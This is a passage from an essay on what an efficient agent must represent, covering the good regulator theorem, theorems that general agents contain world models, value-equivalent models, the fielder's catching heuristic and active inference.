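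People seem to adjust how much information they retain to suit the task. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) showed students 49 coloured circles for half a second and then asked which of two or four colours had appeared most often. In an earlier study with a similar task, Jiwon Yeon and Dobromir Rahnev found that people seemed to retain only the most common colour. Lee and colleagues suspected this was because that colour had always been one of the options, so nobody needed to remember the others.

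They ran three experiments with 30 students each, and compared models in which a person remembers one colour, two colours or all four. In the first, the colours appeared 16, 11, 11 and 11 times, and some questions left out the most common colour. The one-colour model fitted best, but the evidence for it over the other two was weak. In the second, the colours appeared 20, 17, 9 and 3 times, so remembering two was enough for every question except a comparison of the two rarest. When the most common colour was always an option, the two-colour model was about 54 times as likely as the one-colour model and 13 times as likely as the four-colour model, judging by the average fit for each student. In the third, half of the questions compared the two rarest colours, which now appeared 6 times and once, and the four-colour model was about a million times as likely as the two-colour model.

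The second and third experiments support the view that people keep more information when they need it. The evidence that people use very simple representations in easy tasks is weaker, because the first experiment hardly distinguished the models. The experiments differed in their colours and participants as well as their questions. To answer the new questions in the third experiment, students only had to remember something about the rarer colours, much less than a full probability distribution. Lee and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that people represent probabilities in the strict sense.

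### No method is best in every world

Take-the-best won in some artificial environments and lost in others. In the 1990s, the American mathematician David Wolpert proved that no method can win everywhere if every possible world counts equally and the score is the number of correct predictions about cases the learner hasn't seen. He and William Macready proved a similar result for methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. People call these the no-free-lunch theorems.

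A small example shows why the result about learning holds. Suppose the forager has tested two of four pools and found both clean. The other two may both be clean, both be foul, or be one of each in either order. If she predicts that they are clean too, she gets 2, 0, 1 and 1 right in these four cases. If she predicts that they are foul, she gets 0, 2, 1 and 1 right. Both rules average one correct prediction out of two, as does any other rule.

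Induction would be no better than guessing only if all four worlds were equally likely. Weighting every pattern of pools equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each pool, so even a thousand clean pools would be no evidence about the next. Solomonoff's predictor can learn because it instead gives more weight to patterns that a short program can produce. The theorems show that induction needs some assumption, and Gigerenzer and Brighton note that this applies to heuristics too.

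The tie between the rules also depends on scoring them by the number of correct predictions. Under the Brier score, a forager with a credence of 0.5 for each untested pool gets a penalty of 0.25 per pool in every world, while the two confident rules average 0.5. The evidence about the first two pools still doesn't help any forager predict the others.

The theorems therefore imply that the ranking of learning methods depends on context, but they don't imply that truth does. In each of the four worlds, both rules face the same facts, and anyone can see which rule got closer to them. If every pattern really were equally likely, an efficient agent should not learn at all, because learning would use computation without any benefit.

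### Whether efficiency only puts a price on truth

A defender of truth could accept everything so far and say that efficiency only determines how much truth an agent can reach, and that heuristics are ways of reaching it with little computation. On this view, take-the-best is impressive because its predictions are more accurate than those of its rivals. Todd and Gigerenzer's *Environments That Make Us Smart* likewise sets out to explain how simple heuristics produce accurate decisions. The forager who draws one sample at each fork is less accurate on each choice, but makes more correct choices in the time she has.

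This seems right about the evidence for heuristics. But if efficiency only limited how much an agent could think, then of two agents that did the same amount of thinking, the one with more accurate predictions should do better, and sometimes it does worse. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that people's tendency to give too much weight to extreme events may be a rational use of limited time. We can test this idea on the forager who hears a rustle, where 5 rustles in 100 come from predators, staying when there is a predator means a loss of 99, and fleeing from nothing means a loss of 1.

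Suppose she has time to imagine only one cause for each rustle, and flees if she imagines a predator. If she imagines causes as often as they really occur, she predicts about 90 per cent of them correctly, but she nearly always stays, and loses about 475 over 100 rustles. If she instead imagines each cause in proportion to its probability multiplied by what is at stake, predators have a weight of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 and harmless causes have a weight of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so she imagines a predator about 84 per cent of the time. With the same effort, she now predicts only about 20 per cent of causes correctly, but her loss falls to about 159.

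The defender can reply that imagining a predator is different from believing that one is there. If the agent knows that she imagines predators too often, she can still have a credence of 0.05 that one is there, and with that credence she would flee every time and lose only 95. But she only has time to take one sample, which leaves her no time to work out the credence and weigh it against her utilities.

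A program that flees from every rustle does equally well, and it needs no sample, credence or calculation. Similarly, a fielder can catch a ball without working out where it will land. Whether always fleeing is the best program still depends on how common predators are, but the agent running it doesn't have to represent that fact. A bounded-optimal design would include a more accurate representation only if it improved the agent's actions enough to outweigh the extra computation.

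## What an agent that succeeds at many tasks must represent

A program that flees from every rustle can do well without representing how common predators are, but only because it has one task. If it also had to hunt predators or choose a safe camp, it would need to know more about them. Several theorems address whether success at enough tasks forces an agent to be accurate even if nobody rewards accuracy. Most of them concern world models, internal representations that predict how the world changes, including in response to the agent's actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for other things, such as video generators, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

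### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a thermostat, which responds to changes in the temperature outside. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, count a regulator as successful if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which means that they are as predictable as they can be. They prove that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. In symbols, there is a function

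h: S → R

from the states of the system, S, to the regulator's actions, R. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, and infer that a brain must model its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival.

The proof is short. Suppose that on cold days a thermostat sometimes heats a room to 20 degrees and sometimes to 22, and that 20 is the more common temperature overall. Always heating the room to 20 on cold days would make the temperature more predictable, so the thermostat is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between actions that have the same result, such as turning on either of two identical heaters. Always turning on the same heater would be simpler and work just as well.

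This is much weaker than the slogan that every good regulator must be a model. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. The function h can also be trivial. If a room is so well insulated that it always stays at 20 degrees, the simplest optimal thermostat does nothing in any weather, yet it still counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy doesn't require a comfortable room, so a thermostat that kept it at exactly 50 degrees would also be optimal.

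John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) objects that "making a model" normally means working out a system's variables or structure from some information about them. In his reading, Conant and Ashby prove only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then acted based on that state, not that it does this internally.

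Later theorems use stricter or clearer definitions. In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares with Conant and Ashby's result. Under this principle, a perfect regulator must contain a part that reproduces the dynamics of whatever disturbs the system. For example, if the temperature outside rises and falls in a daily cycle, something in the regulator must follow the same cycle. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses another definition, on which every good regulator has a model, though the model may be trivial. An agent may therefore not need to know much to be good at one task.

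### Coping with changes to the world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the highest it could have had. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which predicts what would happen if someone intervened in the world.

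Frequencies alone don't provide such a model. The forager knows that scum is more common on foul pools than on clean ones, but this could be because scum makes water foul or because it grows on water that is already foul. The difference matters if someone starts keeping the pools free of scum. If scum is only a symptom, 20 per cent of the pools will still be foul, but if it is the cause, the figure will fall to about 3 per cent, the current rate among scum-free pools.

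The theorem covers single decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a medical diagnosis. The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore it. When the environment changes, the agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The changes include fixing or altering any variable, whether or not the agent can observe it, and choosing at random between such changes.

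An observer who knows the agent's utilities can recover its causal model by finding the point at which its choices switch. Take the forager's earlier utilities of 10 for clean water, −30 for foul water and 0 for walking on. Let f be the proportion of pools that would be foul if someone kept them free of scum. She has to decide whether to drink before she sees the pool. She knows that with probability q someone has kept it free of scum, and that otherwise someone has poisoned it. The expected utility of drinking is

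q(10 − 40f) − 30(1 − q)

which is zero when q = 0.75/(1 − f). If she starts drinking when q passes 0.94, then f is 0.2 and scum is only a symptom. If she starts at 0.78, then f is about 0.03 and scum makes the water foul.

A forager who treated scum as the cause when it was a symptom would drink when q was 0.85 and lose 2.8 on average, compared with walking on. So she can keep her regret low across all these mixtures only if she has the cause right. The general proof repeats the procedure for each variable while holding the others fixed, starting with the variables that affect utility directly and working back to their causes.

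If the agent is optimal, we can recover the exact causal model from its choices in almost every task of this kind. If it has a little regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be undetectable. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions for any utility function that depends on the model's variables.

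The first result depends on a demanding set of changes. A forager who never meets a pool that someone has skimmed or poisoned can do well without knowing what causes what. The recovered model is also limited to variables that affect the agent's utility, including signs it uses to decide. If the colour of the stones in a pool doesn't affect the water, her health or her choice, she can believe anything about it without increasing her regret.

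### Pursuing many goals in one world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the world fixed and vary the goals. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and does not change over time.

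The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next time step or eventually. The agent may also have to achieve several of these simple goals in order, and the number in the sequence is the overall goal's depth. Sometimes the agent can choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

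Richens and colleagues require only that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. They assume nothing about how the agent works or whether its preferences are consistent. They show how to use the agent's choices among such goals to recover the probability of any transition between states.

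Take a world with two states, in which a pool is either dry or full. Digging in the dry pool fills it with probability 0.3, while waiting never does. If it is full, waiting will eventually let it dry out. An observer who doesn't know the figure of 0.3 sets the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- dig first, and then fill the pool in at most k of ten attempts
- wait first, and then fill it in more than k of ten attempts

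An attempt means digging when the pool is dry. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two options, so the observer can see which one it chose without watching the attempts. The chances of success for the best possible agent are:

| k | At most k of ten attempts succeed | More than k succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best agent waits first when k is 2 and digs first when k is 3. The switch at 3 suggests a probability of about 3/10. The probability must be between about 0.26 and 0.36, since otherwise the agent would have switched at a different k. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306.

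A less competent agent reveals less. If δ is 0.5, the agent could switch at 2, 3 or 4 in the ten-attempt example, because in each case the option it chose would have at least half the chance of success of the better one. In general, if p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt takes two steps (getting to the dry pool and digging, then reaching the required result) and the first action adds one more. With p = 0.3 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.14. Quadrupling the depth roughly halves this limit. Richens and colleagues prove that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

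An agent can still be badly wrong about rare events. If digging succeeded only once in 100 attempts, the limit on the error at depth 21 would be about 0.03, three times the probability of success. So an agent that is good at goals of this depth could treat digging as if it never succeeds. To rule this out, the agent would need to be more reliable or succeed at longer sequences.

### Agents with only immediate goals

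Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at immediate goals without knowing any of these probabilities. If the forager only wants the pool to be full at the next step, she should dig, whether digging works 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. She needs to know which action is better but not how much better. An observer who sees only choices like this can't put any limits on the probability that digging works.

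This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which can recover a detailed model from agents that make a single decision because it uses mixtures with known odds. If the observer offered the forager a choice between digging and a coin toss that would fill the pool half the time, her choice would show whether she thought digging worked more or less than half the time. The 2025 theorem doesn't assume such a coin exists, and uses repeated attempts for comparison instead. So an agent may need accurate probabilities even for a single immediate choice, if it has to weigh one action against others whose odds it knows.

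### What the choices show about the agent's mind

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without learning a world model. They present this as a challenge to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. In Brooks's view, intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations as an agent senses the world and acts on it.

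Brooks has a partial reply. The goals in the proof make an agent commit to one option before it can try digging, but animals can often try something first and change course if it fails. If the forager could dig a few times before choosing, she could begin without knowing how often digging works. Trying first would not help if a wrong first attempt was fatal, and Richens and colleagues suggest that such dangers could have led animals to evolve world models.

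The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. An agent could choose its actions from a huge table listing the right one for every goal and every possible history. An observer could recover the figure of 0.3 from the table, although nothing in the agent predicts what digging will do. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown whether an agent uses its model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

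Efficiency is a reason to expect an agent to have something more like a real model. The table needs separate entries for every number of attempts and every value of k, while an agent that stored only the probability, 0.3, could calculate the right choice each time. Calculating takes time, so the best design depends on how much memory and time the agent has. But the more goals there are, the more memory the agent saves by storing the probability instead of the table.

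In their experiments, Richens and colleagues randomly generated a world with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. They then used a simpler version of the recovery procedure. With the depth setting at 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. At a setting of 100, these figures were 0.156 and 0.032, and raising the setting to 600 made almost no further difference. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee these results.

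However, all these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their training data. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone, even when the agent is far from perfect. It doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

### Worlds that the agent can see only in part

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always knows the state of the world, which real agents rarely do. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed worlds and to agents that choose partly at random. It also proves that agents less general than those the original theorem requires contain enough information to recover a model.

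Any such extension is limited, because success can force an agent to represent a hidden fact only if the fact affects what the agent observes or whether it achieves its goals. Suppose two underground springs take turns feeding a pool, and their water is the same in every way the agent could detect. If its goals depend only on what it can observe, it will do equally well whether it believes in one spring or two. Solomonoff's predictor has the same problem with two programs that always give the same output.

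### Models that predict only what matters

Some AI researchers deliberately build agents with models that leave out most of the truth. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it on whatever helps it to plan. The usual way to estimate the value of a state is to combine the immediate reward with the value of the states that may follow:

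updated value = expected reward + γ × Σ P(next state) × value(next state)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. This calculation is called a Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions that assign values to states, if they always produce the same updates.

Suppose the forager's net has a 10 per cent chance of catching a frog, a 50 per cent chance of catching a fish and a 40 per cent chance of catching nothing. A frog and a fish are each worth 8 as food. If we ignore rewards along the way and set γ to 1, the net is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. A model that swaps the chances of frogs and fish also gives 4.8, so it works as well as the true model for planning meals. A model that predicts only "food" or "no food" works equally well and has less to store.

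MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without knowing their rules, uses a model of this kind. One neural network turns the current position into a list of numbers. Another takes the list and a possible move, and predicts the reward and a new list. A third network predicts from each list how well the game will go and which moves are promising. MuZero plans by trying out moves on these lists. Training improves its predictions of rewards, outcomes and promising moves, but doesn't require the lists to describe the pieces on the board. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps to explain the success of MuZero and several similar systems.

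*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes ignoring aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as an advantage over older methods, which may waste effort modelling them. Ignoring them becomes a disadvantage when the task changes. Suppose the forager now needs frogs for medicine, so that a frog is worth 10 and a fish nothing. The net is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, but the model that swaps frogs and fish gives it a value of 5. If looking for frogs under stones is worth 3, she will wrongly choose the net. The model that predicts only "food" can't be used to value the net for this task, because it doesn't distinguish frogs from fish.

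The 2025 theorem is about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. MuZero learns a game to get a high score, so its success is not a counterexample. If MuZero had to reach arbitrary sequences of positions, predicting the score would no longer be enough.

The net example shows how adding tasks can rule out errors in a model. To value the net correctly as a source of food, the model has to give frogs and fish a combined probability of 0.6. To value it correctly as a source of medicine, it has to give frogs a probability of 0.1. Only the true probabilities meet both conditions. The model would have to represent how many of the frogs are male only if it had another task that depended on their sex.

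### Whether breadth makes truth context-free

If an agent can achieve enough different goals, what it must know no longer depends on which goals it prefers. Suppose one agent wants the pool full and another wants it dry. If each can achieve any sequence of full and dry states as well as possible, both agents' choices must reveal a probability of about 0.3. This is a stronger requirement than in the evolutionary simulations with many payoff functions, where success required only that perception preserve a rough order.

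The standard still depends on how we divide the world into states. If the only states are "dry" and "full", no goal can depend on whether rain or a spring fills the pool, so an agent can perform perfectly on every goal and be wrong about where the water comes from. If we add separate states for rainwater and spring water, the agent must learn the difference, but it can still be wrong about what minerals the water contains. The theorem requires accuracy about the distinctions the states include, but gives no reason to include one distinction rather than another.

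Any limited agent has to be good at some goals and bad at others, so its tasks determine which truths it needs. A defender of truth could reply that the states should include every real difference in the world. An agent able to achieve any goal in such a world would need a very accurate picture of it, whatever it wanted. This is the strongest case for connecting competence with a context-free standard, but it applies only to an agent with an impossible range of abilities.

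Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be perfect at every goal in a fixed world without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. If scum and foulness always appear together in the pools, the forager may need to know only how likely they are to appear after each action. But if someone may start skimming off the scum, she needs to know which causes the other. An agent can therefore need causal knowledge to do well at one goal across many altered worlds, even if it could achieve every goal in a single fixed world without it.

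A wider range of tasks therefore broadens the context that determines what an agent must represent, but doesn't remove it. As agents become able to do more things, they will have to agree about more facts, even if their purposes are very different, because the facts don't depend on their purposes. But they won't necessarily come to want those facts for their own sake. If nobody ever needed to dig again, an agent that has the figure of 0.3 only because its goals require it would lose nothing by forgetting it.

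## What keeping a body alive demands of a mind

An agent can safely forget a fact once none of its goals depend on it. A living thing always needs some facts, because it has to keep finding food and avoiding predators until it dies. Some theorists think the purpose of intelligence is to keep an organism alive, and a few equate intelligence with survival ability. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, defines intelligence biologically as the ability to survive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) He accepts that this definition makes all living things intelligent, and that a reflex is no less intelligent than reasoning if it serves the organism.

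### Intelligence as survival

*Born to act* calls bacteria the most successful domain of life, so they would be extremely intelligent if surviving were all there is to intelligence. Yet they can't even delay an action. When a bacterium looks for food, its receptors pass signals directly to the molecular motor that moves it. Roughly speaking, it swims straight while the chemical signs of food are good, and otherwise tumbles until it faces a random new direction.

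Bruiger has a partial answer. He says that every living species is clever enough for its niche, and that general intelligence needs a lot of brain tissue, which uses so much energy that it is worth having only where conditions keep changing. This explains why bacteria have done well without brains. But a test that every living species passes can't be used to rank them. On this account, people differ from bacteria in the range of conditions they can cope with, which is close to Legg and Hutter's measure.

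Bruiger's more interesting argument is that food and danger matter to an organism because it continually produces and repairs itself, and will die if its surroundings stop providing what it needs. A reward makes no difference to a machine that depends on nothing, so he thinks a robot with sensors and motors is not yet fully embodied, and any goals it has are really its programmer's. He may be right about where goals come from, but his argument doesn't show that a mind needs a body to pursue goals well. AIXI plans at least as well as any other agent, even though its goal is stipulated.

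### Limits, deadlines and fatal mistakes

A body must keep variables such as temperature and stored energy within limits, and these limits affect which facts an agent needs. Suppose the forager can gather berries, which always brings 3 units of food, or hunt, which brings 0 or 6 with equal probability. Both average 3. If she needs 4 units to live through the night, she will die if she gathers berries but has an even chance of surviving if she hunts. If she needs only 2, berries are the safe choice, since hunting would still leave her with nothing half the time. She therefore has to know how much the yield of each option varies and how hungry she is, as well as the average yield.

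Some mistakes are also irreversible. Suppose one trail brings a forager 10 units of food a day with a 1 per cent daily risk of death, and another brings 8 with a risk of 0.1 per cent. If nothing else kills her, she can expect to live about 100 days on the first and 1,000 on the second, and to collect roughly 1,000 units against 8,000. She can't learn the risk of death by trial and error. About 60 per cent of foragers would survive 50 days on the dangerous trail, and they would have no fatal accident of their own to learn from. They would have to learn the risk from near misses or other people's deaths, or inherit a fear of whatever makes the trail dangerous.

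Bodies also face deadlines, which penalise slow thinking. But they give an agent the great advantage of being able to change what it senses by moving. Sometimes this lets it replace a difficult calculation with a simple rule.

### How a fielder catches a ball

Suppose a ball flies 40 metres in 4 seconds at a constant horizontal speed. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball is 15, 20 and 15 metres above eye level after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. Let α be the angle at which a fielder looks up to see the ball. The tangent of α is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from her. If she stands still, the tangent changes as follows.

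| Seconds | Ball lands where she is | Ball lands 5 m in front | Ball lands 5 m behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

When she is in the right place, tan α rises by the same amount every second. If the rise is slowing, she should run forwards, and if it is speeding up, she should run backwards. The physicist Seville Chapman published this result in 1968, and psychologists call the strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

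It works while she is running, too. If she moves so that tan α rises at a constant rate c, then at every moment t

height of ball = c × t × horizontal distance to ball

When the ball comes back down to eye level, its height is zero but c × t is not, so the distance must be zero and the ball has reached her. This calculation doesn't use gravity or the ball's speed. It would hold even if the wind bent the ball's path, as long as she could run fast enough to keep the rate constant.

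In the first column, the tangent of the angle rises at a steady rate, while the angle itself rises from about 27 to 45 and then 56 degrees. People often describe the strategy as holding the angle steady, which is inaccurate.

McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, tested the strategy by projecting tennis balls at six people from a height of nearly 15 metres. They analysed 165 catches and, for 88 of them, checked whether the fielder's view of the ball before setting off predicted the direction of the run. Changes in the rate at which tan α rose correctly predicted whether the fielder would run forwards or backwards 81 times. A rival theory, that people run so as to make the ball's apparent path a straight line, was right 51 times, no better than chance. But many different paths keep tan α rising steadily, and McLeod and colleagues admit that nobody knew why people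 choose the ones they do.

Ordinary catches also can't show that fielders don't predict where the ball will land, because someone who did might take a similar path. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, therefore had people chase simulated balls, some of which moved in physically impossible ways. According to Brown University (2010), where they did the research, the participants were 12 baseball and softball players, who kept adjusting their movements to the ball's optical acceleration and relied little on prediction.

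A newer experiment points the other way. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) raised or lowered gravity in a virtual world by 10 per cent. They built a model of a fielder who combines what she sees with assumptions about gravity and the ball's size, and keeps updating her estimate of where and when the ball will land. The paths of the 11 people they analysed changed with gravity as the model predicted, if the model gave about 19 per cent of the weight to Earth's normal gravity and the rest to the simulated gravity. The optical strategy couldn't reproduce these changes, even with extra adjustable parameters. At normal gravity the two accounts predict almost the same paths, so Aguado and López-Moliner think their model is compatible with the earlier results.

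However, their task favoured prediction. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and people had to press a button when they thought it had come down to eye level. The optical strategy doesn't help when the ball is out of sight. The paths already differed before the ball vanished, but people knew it would vanish and may have relied on prediction more than they would on a real field.

Fielders could also use both methods. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, argue that behaviour that looks like a simple catching rule can be the best solution for an agent that is uncertain about the ball. Aguado and López-Moliner describe the agent in this model as relying on prediction when it has little time to watch. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) also treats chasing and prediction as two ends of a range,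 with the balance between them depending partly on uncertainty.

A fielder who uses only the optical strategy has no belief about where the ball will land, but she still has to be right about how tan α is changing. If she thinks its rise is speeding up when it is slowing down, she will run the wrong way.

### Robots, affordances and the enactive view

Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model, built robots on this principle. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1980s and collected empty drink cans. The part of its program that detected cans steered the robot until one was in front of its arm, but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning. This worked because the wheels usually stopped in front of a can. If they stopped for another reason, the arm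 would reach even with no can there, just as an inherited disgust at scum misleads a forager in a valley where the algae are harmless.

The American psychologist James Gibson thought that animals perceive the world without building internal representations of it. In his view, they mainly perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that the environment offers a particular body. A step affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. In 1984 William Warren found that both short and tall people judged a step too high to climb in the normal way once its height was more than about 0.88 times the length of their legs.

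Wilson (2021), in *Interface Theory vs Gibson*, uses affordances, the things an animal can do with an object, to answer Hoffman's claim that perception tracks payoffs instead of truth. If affordances are real properties of the world and the animal perceives them directly, its perception can track payoffs and be accurate at once. This fits the earlier point that whether a human can drink some water is a fact for observers of any species. But direct perception needs something in the light, sound or smell that reliably indicates the affordance, and some affordances have no such sign. Of the 58 pools without scum in the forager's district, 2 are foul. She can't tell by looking which 2 they are, so she needs a credence that a given pool is safe, and Gibson's theory doesn't explain how she gets one.

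The philosopher Andy Clark takes a middle position. He thinks that many animals have action-oriented representations, which describe the world and direct action at the same time. A bacterium's signal, for instance, might mean both "more food this way" and "keep going". The philosopher Anthony Chemero argues in his 2009 book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* that even these are usually unnecessary. Once we have equations for how an animal and its surroundings affect each other, he thinks, calling part of the system a representation explains nothing more. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* makes a similar case using the example of the outfielder. Both of the outfielder's possible visual strategies involve moving in a certain way relative to the ball, without predicting where it will be.

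The enactive view, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), goes further. It holds that a living thing brings forth a world of significance through its own activity, rather than recovering a ready-made one. In an example Thompson has used, sugar is food only because organisms such as bacteria can digest it. This is true, but a bacterium can't make something food by treating it as food. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swim towards some chemicals they can't digest.

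### Active inference

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to describe perception, learning and survival with one equation. *Active inference and learning* starts from the premise that everything minimises a quantity called free energy. The version in Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, is

F = KL[Q(x) || P(x | o)] − ln P(o)

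Here o is what the agent observes, x is what it can't observe directly, Q is its current credences about x, and P is its model of how x and o are related. The first term measures the gap between its credences and the posterior its model implies, and is zero when they match. The second measures how surprising the observation is according to the model.

Suppose the forager sees scum but keeps her old credence of 0.2 that the pool is foul. She had given scum a probability of 0.42, so her surprise is −ln 0.42 ≈ 0.87. The gap between 0.2 and the posterior of 0.43 adds about 0.12, for a free energy of 0.98. If she updates to 0.43, the gap disappears and free energy falls to 0.87. She can't reduce it further by thinking, because the surprise depends only on what she saw. To reduce her surprise, she has to act so that she observes something else next time.

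Friston's theory includes survival by building preferences into the model P, which gives a high probability to the observations the organism needs, such as a blood temperature of 37 degrees. According to *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, evolution has set these expectations in a bacterium's genome, and they fix the range within which its energy and chemistry should stay.

When choosing an action, the agent minimises expected free energy, which is equivalent to choosing the action with the highest value of

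expected information gain + expected ln P(o)

The second term is highest when the agent expects the observations it prefers. Suppose the forager knows one pool well. It is clean on 80 per cent of days and foul on the rest, at random, so she learns nothing by drinking there. Another pool, which is new to her, is either always clean or always foul, and her credence that it is clean is 0.6. She would learn which from one drink, an information gain of 0.67. If her preferences are mild, her model gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling well after a drink and 0.1 to feeling ill. If they are strong, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001.

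| Preferences | Pool | Information gain | Expected ln P(o) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Familiar | 0 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Mild | New | 0.67 | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Strong | Familiar | 0 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Strong | New | 0.67 | −2.76 | −2.09 |

With mild preferences, she tries the new pool, although she is more likely to fall ill there. If it is clean, she keeps going back, since its total is now −0.11. If it is foul, its total falls to −2.30 and she returns to the familiar pool. With strong preferences, she never tries the new pool.

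The information term makes this agent different from the ones in Good's theorem, which want information only because it might improve a later choice. Suppose the forager knows that this is the last drink she will ever need. Whatever she learns will be useless, but the totals in the table are the same, so with mild preferences she still goes to the worse pool, because active inference treats information as valuable in itself. Supporters of the theory could reply that real animals rarely know which choice is their last, and that a general taste for information would help them with all the earlier ones.

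### The dark-room objection

A well-known objection is that an agent trying to minimise surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. In 2012 Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied that surprise depends on the agent's model, and that animals' models give a high probability to food, light and movement. If the forager's model gives hunger a probability of 0.01, every observation of hunger in the dark room has a surprise of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, even if she was certain it was coming.

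The reply explains why she leaves the room, but it uses "expect" in two senses. After a week in the dark, she predicts with a probability near 1 that she will be hungry tomorrow, while the part of her model that represents her needs still assigns hunger a probability of 0.01. As a forecast, 0.01 would be far too low. It makes sense only as a preference, so ln P(o) functions as a utility written as the logarithm of a probability. Active inference therefore doesn't derive the will to live from a desire for accurate predictions. An agent that cared only about predicting correctly, such as the prediction-seeker with the delusion box, would have no reason to leave the room.

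Preferred observations don't guarantee survival either, because an agent might find a way to fake them. In an experiment published in 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave rats a limited time each day to choose between a lever that delivered food and one that stimulated their brains. Some rats chose the stimulation until they starved. If such levers existed in the wild, natural selection would soon remove rats that behaved this way.

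### Agents that learn by acting and agents that explore

Tschantz and colleagues used active inference to study how accurate a useful model has to be. They simulated agents loosely based on bacteria. Each agent could sense only whether it was facing towards or away from a source of chemicals. It could either run forwards or tumble to face a random direction, and had to learn what each action did. While learning, some agents sought only their preferred observation, which was facing the source, and some sought only information. Others combined the two aims by minimising expected free energy, or acted at random. In a later test, all the agents used the combined rule, so any differences came from the models they had learned. The test covered 300 models for each combination of strategy and learning time, and each agent started 400 units from the source.

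Agents that sought only the preferred observation did badly. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36 per cent of them failed to get even 50 units closer to the source in the test. One that Tschantz and colleagues examined had come to believe that tumbling kept it facing the source better than running did, so it always tumbled and never found out what running would do. AIXI can likewise settle on a mediocre policy and never discover a better one. All the agents in the other three groups made some progress.

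The agents that sought information or acted at random learned the most accurate models overall. Those that combined seeking information with pursuing a preference had less accurate models but learned to reach the source in fewer steps. They learned more than any other group about running when facing the source, and much less than the first two groups about everything else. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preferences, so that the agents preferred to move away from the chemicals, they mainly learned about running in the other direction.

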